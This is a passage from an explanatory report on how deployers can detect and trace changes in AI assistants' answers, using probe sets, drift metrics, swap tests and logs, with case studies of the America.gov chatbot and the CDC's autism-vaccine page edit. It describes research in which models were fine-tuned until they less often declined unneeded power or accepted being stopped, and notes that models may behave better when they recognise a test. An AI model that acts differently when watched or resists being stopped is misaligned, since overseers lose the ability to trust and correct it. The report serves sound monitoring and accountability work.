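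## Whether a change can be detected in the answers and traced to its cause

The clinic's software firm can find out that a source has changed without waiting for a complaint, by asking the assistant the same questions every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. When the answers differ, the firm still has to work out which part of the system caused the difference, which is usually harder.

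### Building a probe set

A *probe set* is a fixed list of questions that someone asks repeatedly to see whether the answers have changed. For the clinic, the firm might write 50 questions on subjects where a wrong answer is dangerous or where people disagree. These could include the maximum dose of paracetamol for a heavy drinker, whether an antidepressant is safe with ibuprofen, and what options somebody has with an unwanted pregnancy. The questions have to go through the whole system, including the search, the interaction checker and the moderation service, because the firm would miss every change in a source if it sent them straight to the model.

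Because a model's answers vary, the firm asks each question several times, preferably in several wordings. It then scores each answer for refusal (whether the assistant answered), advice (which dose, which warning, whether to see a doctor) and stance (which side of a contested question it favours). Advice is the easiest to score reliably if the firm decides beforehand what to look for. Two people will nearly always agree on whether an answer mentions the risk of bleeding, but may disagree on whether its advice is good.

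Scores from the previous few weeks serve as the baseline. Most firms would use another AI model as the judge, and an update can make that judge stricter or more lenient, as happened in *LLM Judges as Raters*. The firm should therefore keep the old answers as well as their scores, so that the current judge can score both the old and new answers.

A fixed list of questions also goes out of date, since one written last year won't cover a drug approved last month. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing a deployed AI system's value against its costs and risks, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of questions and a fresh one. Only the fixed set allows a direct comparison with earlier results, but the fresh set can reveal problems on subjects nobody had thought to test.

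### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas and colleagues also propose a simple measure of how much a system has changed between version *t* and the next:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a request drawn from those the system normally receives, and *g_t(x)* is the type of outcome version *t* produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, *D* is the share of requests in the fixed set whose outcome type changes.

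Suppose the fixed set has 200 questions. After a moderation update, the assistant declines 9 that it used to answer and answers 3 that it used to decline. The refusal rate rises by only 3 percentage points (6 questions), but *D* is 6% (12 questions). The three new answers might be the dangerous ones, and a chart of the refusal rate would not show them. The firm can read the 12 questions to see what changed. A high *D* does not show that anything is wrong, since an update can also improve outcomes.

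As Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, the measure can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, *D* is zero if the assistant changes its maximum dose of paracetamol from 4 grams to 8 or drops its warning about bleeding, because it has still answered the question. The measure therefore works much better for changes to a moderation service, which mainly affect whether patients get an answer, than for changes to a leaflet or interaction checker, where the firm also needs the scores for advice.

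The formula also assumes that each version always makes the same choice, but a model's choices can vary between runs. If the assistant randomly declines a borderline question 10% of the time, two runs of the unchanged system will disagree about it 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The firm can correct for this by asking the unchanged system every question twice and subtracting the disagreement between the two runs, as Ning and Li did to get excess answer churn. Abbas and colleagues proposed *D* as part of a conceptual framework and did not test it on a working system.

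### How small a shift a test can find

The best evidence on how sensitive such tests are comes from Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A *disposition* is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model declines power and resources it doesn't need and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and worded each question six ways. Another 35 questions, from a standard benchmark, were plainly harmful requests.

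Kaplan first measured how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Forty combinations of model and settings each answered every question twice. On the questions about power and resources, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

Kaplan then deliberately changed the models by training them further on 6,000 medical answers, a chosen share of which were subtly harmful. Each was compared with the same model trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of the extra training. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each model declined power and resources it didn't need. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this turned on and off.

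| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The test found nothing at harmful shares up to 75% when reasoning was on, although the same model had shifted by 30 points when reasoning was off. If the clinic's software firm turned reasoning off to save money, an old problem could suddenly appear in the answers and look as though a source had just changed. The firm therefore has to test the assistant with the settings that patients get and keep a record of those settings.

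With 30 questions in six wordings, the smallest shift the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 to 11 points, depending mainly on how much the model's answers varied. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these shifts would take four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, because most of the noise came from the tested models, and the judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies again.

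Dangerous answers are usually rare, which makes changes in their rate hard to confirm. To tell a rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂ with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

replies from each version. For a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, this gives about 4,000 replies, which is also Kaplan's figure. Asking 40 questions a hundred times each would not be enough, because replies to the same question tend to go wrong together.

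In a preliminary run, some of the individual scores for seven kinds of behaviour changed but the overall score did not, so the firm should check its scores for medicines, self-harm and abortion separately. The unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a shift that small may only mean that the provider has moved the clinic's requests to different machines.

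Kaplan's shifts came from retraining a model, not from changing a source. The experiment closest to changing a source put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation before each question, written as though Qwen had given the answers itself. They changed the result by less than 1 point. This is only mildly reassuring, partly because reasoning was on and partly because the exchanges were about other questions. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the document that caused the harm contained the answer to the question asked. But with the harmful exchanges, Qwen ran out of room while reasoning and left 55 of 790 questions unanswered, compared with none when the exchanges were correct. A firm that scored only the finished answers would have missed this.

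A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the most test-like questions about power and resources didn't shift any less than answers to the others, so recognising the test probably didn't distort the results much. The clinic could still lower the risk by basing its probes on questions patients have asked, with personal details removed.

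### False alarms and rare changes

Suppose the firm runs its test daily and investigates any result so unusual that it would occur by chance on only 5% of days. It would then have about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). If refusal, advice and stance each have their own alarm and vary independently, at least one alarm will go off by chance on 14% of days, or about once a week.

A firm can investigate fewer false alarms by waiting until the alarm goes off two days in a row. Two false alarms in a row should start on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of days, or about once a year. A real change normally lasts until someone reverses it, so the main loss is a one-day delay, but the firm will miss a change that lasts only a few hours. The calculation assumes that each day's result is independent of the last. That assumption fails if the baseline comes from a single unusual run, because every later day will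 then look abnormal, so the baseline should be an average over many days.

A bigger danger is that none of the probes touches the subject that changed. If a change affects a fraction *f* of questions, the chance that *n* probes drawn at random include at least one affected question is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

When the search index grew sevenfold in Ning and Li's audit, about one answer in ten reversed. Fifty probes would almost certainly have included several of those. But if a publisher's edit to one leaflet affects 1 question in 200, a set of 50 probes has only a 22% chance of including an affected question. For a 90% chance, the firm needs about 460 probes. Asking each of them five times a day produces 2,300 answers a day. At an invented price of one cent per answer, that comes to about $8,400 a year, or $42 for each clinic if a manufacturer supplies 200 of them.

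The firm can do much better by focusing its probes on one topic than by drawing them at random from all questions. Suppose the affected questions are all about medicines, and one patient in ten asks about medicines. Then 1 in 20 of the medicine questions is affected, and 50 probes about medicines have a 92% chance of including at least one affected question. But the firm could not use these probes to detect a change in what the assistant tells pregnant patients.

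Checks on the sources can also help the firm choose its probes. If a leaflet's fingerprint changes, the firm can have its software ask ten questions about that leaflet the same night. The firm can't use fingerprints to detect a hosted checker's new ratings, so in that case it has to guess which questions to ask.

These figures matter for responsibility because they show which changes a careful firm would catch and which it could easily miss. A manufacturer has little excuse for overlooking a change to one answer in ten. But if it asked sensible questions every day and still missed a change to one answer in 200, it has a fairly good excuse, unless the affected question was an obvious one to ask.

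### Swapping the old parts back in

Suppose the alarm is real, and that in the past month the checker's vendor revised its ratings and the model developer released a new version. The firm can separate the effects of the two changes by running the same probes on all four combinations of old and new ratings with old and new model versions. The table gives invented rates of risky answers for each combination.

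| | Old source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 19% |
| New model | 6% | 30% |

The rate has risen by 26 points, from 4% to 30%. The new source alone adds 15 points (19 − 4) and the new model alone adds 2 (6 − 4). That leaves 9 points that appear only when both are new:

$$30 - 19 - 6 + 4 = 9$$

Perhaps the new model follows the checker more closely than the old one did. That would improve its answers while the ratings were sound, but make them worse once the ratings weren't.

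A test that swaps only one part can mislead. Restoring the old source in today's system lowers the rate by 24 points, from 30% to 6%, and restoring the old model instead lowers it by 11, from 30% to 19%. These add up to 35 points, more than the whole 26-point rise, because both include the 9 points from the combination. In a dispute, the vendor could truthfully say that its update added 15 points, and the developer could truthfully put the update's effect at 24. Splitting the 9 points equally would give 19.5 to the source and 6.5 to the model, but the experiment does not show that an equal split is right. If each party answers for the part it controls, neither the vendor nor the developer answers for those 9 points. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate, since it put the two parts together.

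The firm also needs enough questions to trust the result. If each combination has 200 separate questions and the four runs are treated as independent, the 15-point estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 9-point estimate has a margin of more than 9 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions in each combination, that margin falls to about 4 points.

Each additional part doubles the number of combinations of old and new versions. The clinic's assistant has six parts (a model, standing instructions, a document library, a search service, an interaction checker and a moderation service), which makes 64 combinations, more than anyone would run. If the firm can tell from its records that only two parts changed, it has only four combinations to run.

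Sometimes the old part no longer exists. The firm can restore old leaflets from its own copies, but a vendor that has overwritten its ratings may be unable to restore the old checker. In that case, the firm can give the model the checker's recorded replies from March, but only for drug pairs that somebody asked about that month. The firm can use an old hosted model until the developer retires it. If a moderation service has changed, the firm can resubmit saved drafts and compare the new scores with the recorded ones.

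### The records that tracing needs

Abbas and colleagues point out that retrieval creates a record of evidence that operators can inspect and keep versions of. The knowledge inside a model leaves no such record. The evidence helps only if somebody saves it. To run the swap test and interpret the result, the firm needs at least the following for every probe.

| Record | What the firm can do with it |
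|---|---|
| The standing instructions and settings, including whether the model reasons first | Rule out a change that its own staff made |
| The model's exact version and the time of the request | Match a shift in the answers to an update |
| The passages the model received, with their source and rank | Run the question again with the old documents |
| Each tool call and the full reply | Replay the old ratings after the vendor has replaced them |
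| The draft, its moderation scores and the clinic's cut-off | Distinguish a model that declined from a filter that blocked |
| Whether the answer came from a store of earlier answers | Avoid counting one answer many times |

The model's name is not enough for the second row. Kaplan cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues questioned ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which the provider could switch to updated versions. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second round.

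The firm can easily forget to save the draft, because the patient never sees it. If the assistant starts refusing questions about overdoses, the cause could be a more cautious model or a moderation vendor whose scores rose overnight. The firm can tell which within minutes by reading the draft, but may never find out if it saved only the final message.

Probes contain no patient's data, so the firm can keep the records from them for years. Real conversations are more sensitive, and a clinic may have to delete them sooner. A complaint can arrive long after the conversation has been deleted, which is another reason to run probes every day. Good records can hurt the firm in court, but if the firm withholds them, the court may presume a defect under the EU directive.

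No single party has all the information needed to trace a changed answer to its cause. The software firm can log what reached the model, but only the vendor knows why a rating changed. The clinic may have no logs if it bought a finished product, so requiring it to explain a changed answer achieves little unless its contract gives it access to the firm's logs.

### America.gov from the outside

Patients, voters and journalists have none of these records. They can ask questions and compare answers, as reporters did when the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on September 29, 2026. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), the GSA, the agency behind the federal AI clause, runs the site, and the White House's National Design Studio built it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and its answers draw on about 29,000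 government websites. The GSA is therefore the deployer, and the agencies that write those websites are sources.

The chatbot soon contradicted President Trump. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that, when asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. It also said that recent warming is largely due to human greenhouse-gas emissions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began declining "political questions", including whether he had been impeached.

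By the next day, several news organisations had answers from before and after the change. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report published by The Straits Times, describes asking the chatbot on both days whether there had been widespread voter fraud in 2020. The chatbot first answered that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome, but on the second day it said that it did not comment on or analyse past elections.

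The reports differ on how the chatbot answered questions about inflation. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that Daniel Dale, a CNN fact-checker, found on September 30 that the chatbot would no longer say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. When AFP asked the same day about the claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, the chatbot said that official data did not support it. The reports can both be right, because the two questions were worded differently and may have been asked hours apart.

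*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) is the most informative account, because several of Lotz's colleagues at the news site Axios also questioned the chatbot. At about 9:15 a.m. on September 30, it refused to tell Lotz who had won the 2020 election. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. A colleague in Florida found that different wordings sometimes got different responses. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from the launch.

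The reporters established that the chatbot answered some questions on one day and refused them on the next, and that on the second day the result depended on who asked, how and when. They could not establish why. Lotz gives several possible explanations from technical experts. Somebody may have changed the chatbot's standing instructions. The questions may be so close to what the models treat as too political that chance determines whether they answer. Gemini and Grok may handle them differently, and a user can't see which one replied. According to the site, it may also store and reuse some answers for up to two hours.

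Reuse of stored answers could explain why one person still got yesterday's answer after a change, but something else must have produced the first refusal. Reuse also weakens the evidence, because if five people receive the same stored refusal, that is only one observation. None of these reports gives a refusal rate, so nobody can calculate how likely the pattern was to arise by chance.

A changed source looks like the weakest explanation, although the reports don't rule it out. The refusals cited a rule against political commentary, not a lack of information, and they covered the election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace together. If changed documents had caused the refusals, agencies would have had to take down pages on all three subjects and restore them within about a day. A change to the instructions or to a filter fits better, but that doesn't establish who did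 what.

Some coverage went further. Legum (2026) wrote in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot "was censored" within hours. According to the headline on Weissert's report, the White House made it stop answering, although the report itself describes only the changed answers. Dale wrote more carefully that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, and The Straits Times said it was unclear whether anyone had adjusted the settings. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated, which is consistent with every explanation. The GSA did not immediately reply when Lotz asked about its guardrails.

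Outsiders can detect a change more easily if they are already collecting answers when it happens. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how AI systems answer voters' questions, found that Google's AI replaced its written summaries with lists of links on or around February 2, 2026, partway through the research. That change was easy to see because it altered the type of response, not just its content. For America.gov, a group could ask 50 questions in fixed wordings from the day of a launch, leaving more than two hours between rounds to avoid collecting stored answers. After a week it would have a refusal rate for each question and could tell a sudden change from random variation.

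It still couldn't run the swap test, because it can't choose the model, restore yesterday's instructions or see which pages the search returned. The GSA and its contractors could run it. If they kept the right records, they could probably identify the cause in an afternoon, and the GSA could let others check its account by publishing dated copies of the instructions.

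## When a changed answer counts as a fault

After tracing a new answer to an edited page, the clinic's software firm still has to decide whether the answer got worse. The publisher may have corrected a mistake or made one. Experts may also disagree about the subject, and the publisher may have switched from one position to another. Each of the four views needs a standard for telling these cases apart, because nobody should be held liable for a correction.

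### The CDC's page on autism and vaccines

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the US government's main public health agency. Until November 19, 2025, it stated on its website that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", and that no vaccine ingredient had a known link either (CIDRAP News, *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). That day the agency replaced the page. In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC says that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, since research has yet to exclude a link with the vaccines that babies get. It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

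The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk. It explained in a footnote that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor. Cassidy had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine campaigner, for health secretary only after Kennedy promised to leave such statements up.

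Kennedy's department, which oversees the CDC, justified the change by arguing that the old statement had violated the Data Quality Act. This law requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. According to Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link*, a spokesman, Andrew Nixon, said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science" but did not answer questions about its timing or who was involved. Axios adds, citing the *Washington Post*, that nobody had consulted the CDC's career scientists.

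The CDC is right that studies can't rule out every possible effect. Whatever the suspected cause, a study can only show that any effect is too small for that study to detect. In *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, a FactCheck.org article, the psychiatry professor David Mandell points out that nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism either.

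Researchers can, however, test each suspected cause repeatedly, and have done so, starting with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which a fraudulent British study had blamed for autism. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study of more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom had an autism diagnosis. The study found no significant difference in autism risk between children who had received the MMR vaccine and those who had not. The American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and says they show no link.

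The CDC's case is somewhat stronger for the other vaccines babies get in their first year. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A federal review in 2021 found no new studies on the question. FactCheck.org replies that researchers have studied most infant vaccines for autism in some way, though not always one at a time.

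Recent suspicion has centred on the aluminium in some of these vaccines. A study published in July 2025 followed more than 1.2 million Danish children and found no association between that aluminium and autism. The CDC picks out one result from the study's supplementary material, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. But the study's secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. Even if aluminium had no effect, about 27 of those would look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% level (540 × 0.05).

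Within a day, the pediatrics academy and more than 40 other medical groups condemned the change in a joint statement and urged the CDC to "return to its long history of promoting evidence-based information", according to Guts and Growth's *CDC Website Changed to Include False Claims About Autism and Vaccines* (2025). Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer in August, told CIDRAP News that she would not trust the agency's information on autism.

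The CDC has edited the page since then but has kept its main claim. In July 2026 it added a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. That won Cassidy's support for the nominee to lead the agency, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. On September 5, 2026, the page still described the old statement as not evidence-based, but the footnote about the Senate agreement was gone, so the page no longer explained why its heading contradicts its text. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August that the department's own research had yet to find any link between vaccines and autism.

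### Whether chatbots changed their answers

No published study appears to have tested whether chatbots answered differently after the edit. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths, but it did not compare answers from before and after the edit. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects and got some right answers and some wrong ones. That chatbot draws on government websites, so the CDC's new wording is likely to appear in its answers. But it opened ten months after the edit, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

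A chatbot could plausibly give either the old conclusion or the new one. Its model probably learned the old conclusion from decades of text, but a search may give it the new page. Search software often cuts pages into short passages, so the model might receive the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" without the text that contradicts it. A researcher could still run the test with Ning and Li's method, because copies of the CDC's old page survive.

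The new wording seems to affect people who read it directly. *Words matter*, from CIDRAP News, describes a study in *Science* that divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One group read the old page and another read the new one. The new version made vaccines seem less safe.

### Four standards applied to one question

Suppose a parent asks the clinic's assistant in December 2025 whether vaccines cause autism. The assistant might give its old answer and still credit it to the CDC. It might repeat the CDC's new wording. Or it might explain that large studies have found no link, that the CDC changed its page in November and that medical bodies dispute the change. The table shows how these answers fare under four standards. Assume that the clinic has promised patients that a doctor approves everything the assistant tells them, but a doctor has approved only the old answer.

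| Standard | Old answer, credited to the CDC | CDC's new wording | Studies, edit and objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the named source | Fault | Pass | Pass |
| Agreement with the weight of evidence | Pass | Fault | Pass |
| Consistency with the clinic's promise | Pass | Fault | Fault until a doctor approves it |
| Disclosure that the source changed | Fault | Fault | Pass |

Fidelity to the source is the easiest standard to apply, because checking an answer against a page takes no medical knowledge. It would have caught the error made by Air Canada's chatbot, which contradicted the airline's own page. But an assistant that faithfully repeats an official error also meets this standard, and here the parent would come away with a false impression of the science.

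For some questions, though, fidelity to the source is the right standard. In December 2025 a CDC advisory committee stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. A parent who asks what the committee recommends should get a different answer after that vote, whether or not the decision was wise, but a parent who asks whether the vaccine is safe should get the same answer as before.

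The evidence standard gives the right result on vaccines and autism, but someone has to weigh the evidence, and many American clinics would have relied on the CDC for that. The pediatrics academy is a reasonable replacement in this case because so much research has reached the same conclusion. With a rarely studied drug combination, two competent pharmacists could read the same three papers and disagree. If the checker's vendor then switched from one pharmacist's rating to the other's, the new rating would not be an error, but an assistant that presented it as settled would be at fault.

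An unchanged answer can also become faulty when the evidence changes. The CDC's page describes a 2010 study that found a threefold risk of autism among boys vaccinated against hepatitis B in their first month. In May 2026 the journal retracted the study, citing its "critically small" number of autism cases (31) and an overstated conclusion, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism*. The study's authors disagreed with the retraction. The CDC's page still described the study in September. An assistant that repeated that passage without mentioning the retraction would pass a fidelity check but mislead the parent.

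Whether a changed answer breaks a promise depends heavily on what the clinic promised. If the clinic had promised "current CDC guidance", repeating the new wording would have kept that promise. Promising that a doctor will approve each change keeps out the bad edit but, like pinning, also delays every good one. A clinic could also avoid ever being at fault by promising very little.

Disclosure requires the system to tell users that its source has changed. The website History of Vaccines did this five days after the CDC's edit. It added a note at the top of its article *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* that quoted the CDC's new text, called the claims misleading and said the article was being updated with authoritative sources. The note misdates the edit by a day, but it is otherwise a good model because it also tells readers how to interpret the change.

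A bare notice would leave parents to work that out for themselves, and many are already unsure. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines are proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it definitely true, but most called it "probably true" or "probably false". KFF also found that people online tend to treat a change in official guidance as proof that the earlier guidance was a lie, so an unexplained notice might make matters worse. The CDC more or less passes the disclosure test, since it announced the page update and gave a reason.

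Whether an answer to a factual question about safety is faulty should depend on the evidence, because the parent wants to know about vaccines, not about the CDC. The other standards are still useful for checking attribution, approval and openness.

### Judging an edit without being an expert

A clinic with four doctors can't review 40 studies whenever a health agency changes a page, but it can check whether major independent medical bodies publicly object. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of the agency's edits are improvements, and that these bodies object to 1% of the improvements and 80% of the harmful edits. Out of 10,000 edits, they would object to 95 improvements and 400 harmful ones. An edit that draws an objection has about an 81% chance of being harmful (400 ÷ 495), while one that draws none has about a 1% chance. The clinic could accept the agency's edits by default and hold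 back any that these bodies dispute.

The 80% is the weak point, because medical bodies will notice when an agency reverses a well-known conclusion but may never see an altered figure in a dosing table.

How an agency made an edit is also a clue to whether the edit is reliable. On the CDC's page, the newest research on aluminium and autism appears to be the Danish study, which found no link, and the agency's scientists apparently had no part in the change. Both are reasons to suspect the edit. But a politically motivated statement can still be true. The CDC added its July 2026 statement about root causes to win over a senator, and that statement is reasonable, though limited.

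The clinic could block the one bad page rather than drop the whole source. A researcher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that apart from this update, most of the CDC's information on autism was accurate and helpful.

How much the clinic is to blame depends partly on when its assistant gave the wrong answer. If the assistant repeated the new wording on the morning of November 20, the answer was wrong, but it would be harsh to call the clinic careless. A month later, after dozens of medical and patient groups had objected in public, the clinic would have much less of an excuse.

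### A slogan with no correct label

Some changes can't be judged against a factual answer. Suppose a newspaper screens its readers' comments with an outside moderation service and hides any that score 0.80 or more for hate. The vendor updates its model, and comments that contain "From the river to the sea" go from about 0.60 to about 0.85, so the newspaper starts hiding all of them. Many people who chant the slogan mean it as a call for Palestinian freedom, while many who hear it understand it as a call for the destruction of Israel.

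The newspaper applied the vendor's scores correctly both before and after the update, so fidelity can't determine whether the changed answer is a fault. The vendor may have a written definition of hate, but people disagree about whether the slogan fits it.

Evidence can settle part of the question. Researchers could estimate *q*, the share of comments with the slogan whose writers mean it as a threat. Let *H* be the harm of leaving a threat up and *S* the harm of hiding a legitimate comment. Hiding all the comments does less harm than leaving them up when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*S*, or

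$$q > \frac{S}{S + H}$$

Suppose everyone agrees that *q* is 20%. An editor who thinks a visible threat is nine times as bad as a silenced reader would hide these comments, because *q* is above the 10% threshold which that view implies. An editor who thinks the two are equally bad would leave them up, because the threshold would then be 50%. More research on how people use the slogan would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how bad each outcome is (*H* and *S*).

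The newspaper's promises matter more than the clinic's did, because there is no correct answer for them to block. If the newspaper has told readers that it hides threats but allows political slogans, the update has made it break its own rule, which is a fault whichever editor is right. The newspaper could also promise to treat the slogans of opposing sides alike. That would be worth testing after each update, although people would argue about which slogans are comparable.

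Disclosure also works better than it did for vaccines. Readers can judge a rule about what they may write without understanding epidemiology. If they know about the rule, they can complain or comment elsewhere, though they still can't make the newspaper publish their comments.

### Who sets the baseline

If the deployer is responsible, it should also choose the baseline. The clinic's doctors would decide to follow the pediatrics academy on vaccines, and the newspaper's editors would decide how to treat the slogan. This fits OpenAI's advice that deployers use moderation scores as signals for their own policies. This approach is least comfortable when the deployer is a government. The GSA runs America.gov, so it would set the standard for answers about the government's own claims.

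If the manufacturer is responsible under the EU directive, a court sets the baseline after somebody has been hurt. The court asks what safety the public may expect, and it could hear experts on vaccines and treat an official page as one piece of evidence among others. But hiding a comment causes no damage of a kind the directive covers, so no court would review the slogan's label under it. In practice, the manufacturer would set the baseline through its default settings.

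Making the source responsible works badly if the source also sets the baseline. The CDC would never be at fault, because it decided that the new wording was right. Public bodies do have duties to the people who rely on their pages, but somebody outside the agency has to be able to enforce them. In the lawsuit over the missing health pages, the government argued that the plaintiffs could not enforce the Data Quality Act (also known as the Information Quality Act), which otherwise looks like a suitable standard. If courts accept that argument, the health department can use the Act to justify an edit, but doctors and patients can't use it to challenge that edit. A moderation vendor has a similar advantage, since its definition of hate applies to every customer that doesn't write its own.

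Dividing responsibility among the companies leaves no one responsible for the baseline, because no single company supplies it. They would have to agree on it in advance. The clinic's contract with its software firm could name the pediatrics academy as the reference for childhood vaccines and state who decides when the academy and the CDC disagree. The newspaper's contract could give its editors the final say on slogans and require the vendor to announce any change to its definition of hate. A regulator could set the baseline for medical facts, although one that answers to the same health secretary as the CDC would be a poor choice. Few people would want any regulator to decide which slogans are hateful.
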